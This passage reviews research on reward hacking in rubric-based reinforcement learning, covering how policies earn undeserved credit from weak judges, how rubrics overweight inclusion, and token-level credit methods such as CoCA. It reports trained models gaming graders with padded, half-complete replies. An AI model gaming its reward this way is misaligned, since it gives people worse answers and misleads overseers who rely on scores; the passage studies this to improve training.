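Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions and checked the judge's verdicts against those of three stronger models. With a weak judge, the policy increasingly earned credit it didn't deserve. In medical training, all three stronger models rejected 39 per cent of the newly credited criteria (by weight) early on and 65 per cent later. With a better judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

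Judges most often erred by giving full credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion. The second item in the example rubric has two parts, so a careless judge might accept "I can't help with that" without checking whether the reply offers an alternative. Judges also credited claims that a reply only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the required point.

Using a better judge didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with that judge, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained policy's replies 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

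Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the rubrics may explain this. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for including something, and only 8.6 per cent depended on whether it was correct or left something out. Listing what a reply should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. A supportive assistant might similarly learn to add a warning about insurance, a suggestion to talk to the mother and a reminder to rest, and the daughter would then have to search for the answer to her question. *MoReBench* has a similar imbalance, with negative weights on fewer than one in ten criteria. One of its two scores corrects for length, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion.

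An error that no criterion covers may not lower an answer's score. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) adds errors to medical answers and grades the original and altered versions. The two versions nearly always get the same score unless an error changes the grader's verdict on at least one criterion.

### Attaching criteria to places in the text

A rubric score doesn't tell the learning algorithm which words earned it. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, address this by giving each criterion its own credit:

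$$A_j=\frac{w_j(s_j-\bar s_j)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0}w_i}$$

where $\bar s_j$ is the share of sampled replies to the same message that meet criterion $j$. Suppose 40 per cent of the replies to the daughter acknowledge the difficulty, 40 per cent meet the criterion about the email account, 20 per cent give the warning and 10 per cent suggest overriding her mother. The running reply's credits are then +0.10, +0.20, −0.10 and −0.30. Ordinary rubric training adds these up and gives every token −0.10, which discourages the considerate refusal along with the suggestion to hide the keys.

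*CoCA* instead concentrates each of the two largest credits on the tokens most relevant to its criterion. To find these tokens without anyone having to choose boundaries, a program adds the criterion to the model's prompt and measures how much the model's predictions change at each point in the reply. If this works as intended, most of the +0.20 goes to the third sentence and most of the −0.30 to the last.

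Zhu and colleagues tested several ways of distributing the credit and averaged each one's scores over seven medical and scientific benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 55.3.

| How the credit reaches the tokens | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evenly | 60.3 |
| By relevance to each criterion | 64.5 |
| By average relevance to the selected criteria | 61.7 |
| By relevance, but with the positions shuffled | 53.1 |

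Shuffling the credit left the model worse than no training. The criteria and the judge stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the location of the credit matters. In 54.6 per cent of replies during medical training, the credit for the whole reply had the opposite sign to the credit for at least one criterion.

The missing warning still has no natural location. In the example, its −0.10 isn't one of the two largest credits, so *CoCA* spreads it evenly over the reply. If it were larger, it might fall on whatever the assistant wrote where a warning could have gone, such as the good clause about the insurer.

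Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, ask a judge to assign each criterion to one numbered step of a mathematics solution. On an 8-billion-parameter model, their method raised average accuracy by 3.57 points over ordinary rubric rewards, but it also handled the reward for the final answer differently, so the gain may not come only from assigning criteria to steps. The method again requires dividing the text into steps, and each criterion can belong to only one. In the running example, the reply recognises the mother's right to decide but also suggests that her daughter override it, and the judge would have to assign that conflict to a single step.

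In *DRACO* (2026), which trains AI agents, the judge can cite several steps for one criterion. Uncited steps get the average quality of the cited ones. But every step's credit keeps the same sign as the whole attempt's, so if the running reply had a credit of −0.10, training would still discourage its refusal, only less strongly.

*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a separate model to mark the tokens relevant to each criterion. That model's training labels mark every token for a criterion about overall tone, and none for a required element that is missing. The token-level reward compares tokens within the same reply, so it has no effect when a criterion marks all of them or none. A second reward, for the whole reply, covers those cases. On instruction-following tests, models trained with both rewards satisfied every requirement in a prompt 2.5 percentage points more often, on average, than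 the strongest versions trained with whole-reply rewards alone. An assistant trained this way could learn from the token-level reward not to suggest hiding the keys, but it would learn to warn about the insurance only from the whole-reply reward.
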